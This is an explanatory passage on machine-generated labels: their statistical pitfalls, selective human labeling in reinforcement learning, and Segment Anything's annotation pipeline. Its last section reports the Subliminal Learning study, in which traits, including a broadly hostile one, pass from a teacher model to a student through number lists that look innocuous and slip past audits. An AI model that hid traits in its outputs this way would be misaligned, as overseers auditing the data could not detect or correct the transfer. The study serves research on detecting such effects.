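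In a trial of six models on ten datasets, the models could replace people on some datasets but not others. Those models are now old, so the test is more useful than their scores. The result depends heavily on the allowance. A model can "win" against an expert while being noticeably worse, because the test is for deciding whether the saving justifies the loss in quality.

Labels that pass such a test can still lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The machine labels led to wrong conclusions for about one in three hypotheses with the best models and about half with small models.

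An accurate model can cause this if its mistakes differ between the groups being compared. Suppose 10% of comments about sport and 10% of comments about politics are toxic, but the model wrongly flags an extra 3% of the political ones. With 10,000 comments on each subject, the false 3-point difference is more than six times its standard error, so it looks like a solid finding, and adding more machine labels would make it look even more solid.

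Baumann and colleagues found that human labels were important for avoiding such false findings. Statistical corrections that combine human and machine labels reduced false findings but also missed more real effects. Prediction-powered inference can remove the bias from an estimate, but with only a few hundred human-labeled examples, the margin of error may be too wide to detect a small difference.

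### Which examples people should label

Auditors need random examples because they are measuring the whole collection. For training, it can be much better to choose the examples where a true label would make the most difference.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small models with reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With majority-vote labels, accuracy rose and then collapsed, as in earlier experiments. When they used the answer key to leave out every problem whose majority-vote label was wrong, training became stable. This is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse, but the method isn't practical because it requires the correct answers, which self-labeling is meant to do without.

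They next allowed true labels for only 20% of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, in percent.

| Model | Majority vote only | 20% true labels, random | 20% true labels, chosen | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

True labels for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, because wrong labels among the other four-fifths could still ruin the training. When the problems were carefully chosen, the same number of true labels gave scores within 1 to 4 points of those from full labeling. For the smallest model, true labels for 40% of the problems were enough to match full labeling.

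Some labels are worth more than others. Suppose a model answers 17 × 23 eight times. If it gives 381 five times and 391 three times, the majority vote rewards the wrong answers, and a true label reverses every reward. If all eight answers are wrong, a true label stops the model from being rewarded for a mistake, but there is no right answer to reward. The label therefore changes the training signal more in the first case.

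Calculating that change requires the true label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small networks to predict the change from the model's answers and internal activity. The first selects the 10% to 25% of problems whose majority-vote labels look most reliable, and those problems keep their labels. The second selects the 20% where a true label should change the training signal most. The remaining 55% to 70% are not used in training.

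Much of the benefit may come from discarding those problems. Random selection also worked better when the researchers trained only on the problems with true labels. These labels came from an existing answer key, so the experiment doesn't account for human labeling mistakes or the delay of asking people for labels during training.

Other researchers try to judge reliability without any labels. *SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) weights the rewards a model generates for itself according to patterns in the model's internal activity. This method beat the strongest earlier label-free methods by 2.7 points on average in mathematics, and matched full labeling in some settings. Measuring these results still required problems with known answers.

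### From drawing masks to checking them

Engineers can also save time by changing what people do for each label. In Meta's Segment Anything project, the labels are masks, which mark the exact area that an object covers in an image. Kirillov and colleagues (2023) describe three stages in how the project made them:

1. People drew masks by clicking on objects, with a model's help. As the model improved, the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. This stage produced 4.3 million masks.
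2. The model filled in the objects it was confident about, and people added the ones it had missed. This produced another 5.9 million masks.
3. The model labeled 11 million images by itself, producing 1.1 billion masks.

To check the last stage, professional annotators corrected all the masks in 500 images, about 50,000 in total. For 94% of the masks, the original and corrected versions overlapped by more than 90% (the area they shared, divided by the total area they covered together). This is an impressive result for so little human work, but the annotators started from the model's masks and might have left small faults that they wouldn't have made themselves. Drawing some of the masks from scratch would have been a stricter test.

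By SAM 3, the 2025 version, much of the human work was accepting or rejecting proposed masks and checking whether any objects were missing. Models trained on these decisions then made the same checks, which roughly doubled the speed of the process and let people concentrate on the hardest cases. Checking works well here because anyone can see within seconds whether a mask fits a dog, but checking a proof or a legal opinion can take almost as long as writing one.

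### What an accuracy audit can miss

Labels can also pass every check for correctness and still change a model in ways nobody intended. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Lists from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

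The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers took lists of numbers from a model that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary open-ended questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, which a short calculation helps explain. Suppose the teacher differs from the student's starting point by a small change in parameters, Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how changes in the parameters affect the model's outputs on the training examples. To a good approximation, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step of size η changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. Comparing that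 step with the teacher's own change gives:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training examples are about. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so this no longer follows from the calculation.

In self-labeling, the model that makes the labels and the model that trains on them usually share an origin. A version that has picked up a bad trait can pass it on when it makes labels for another version. This risk is presumably greater for long written solutions than for one-word labels such as "spam", which leave less room for hidden patterns. An audit of the number lists would have found nothing wrong. Engineers can test the trained model's behavior for such traits, but they have to think of the right questions.
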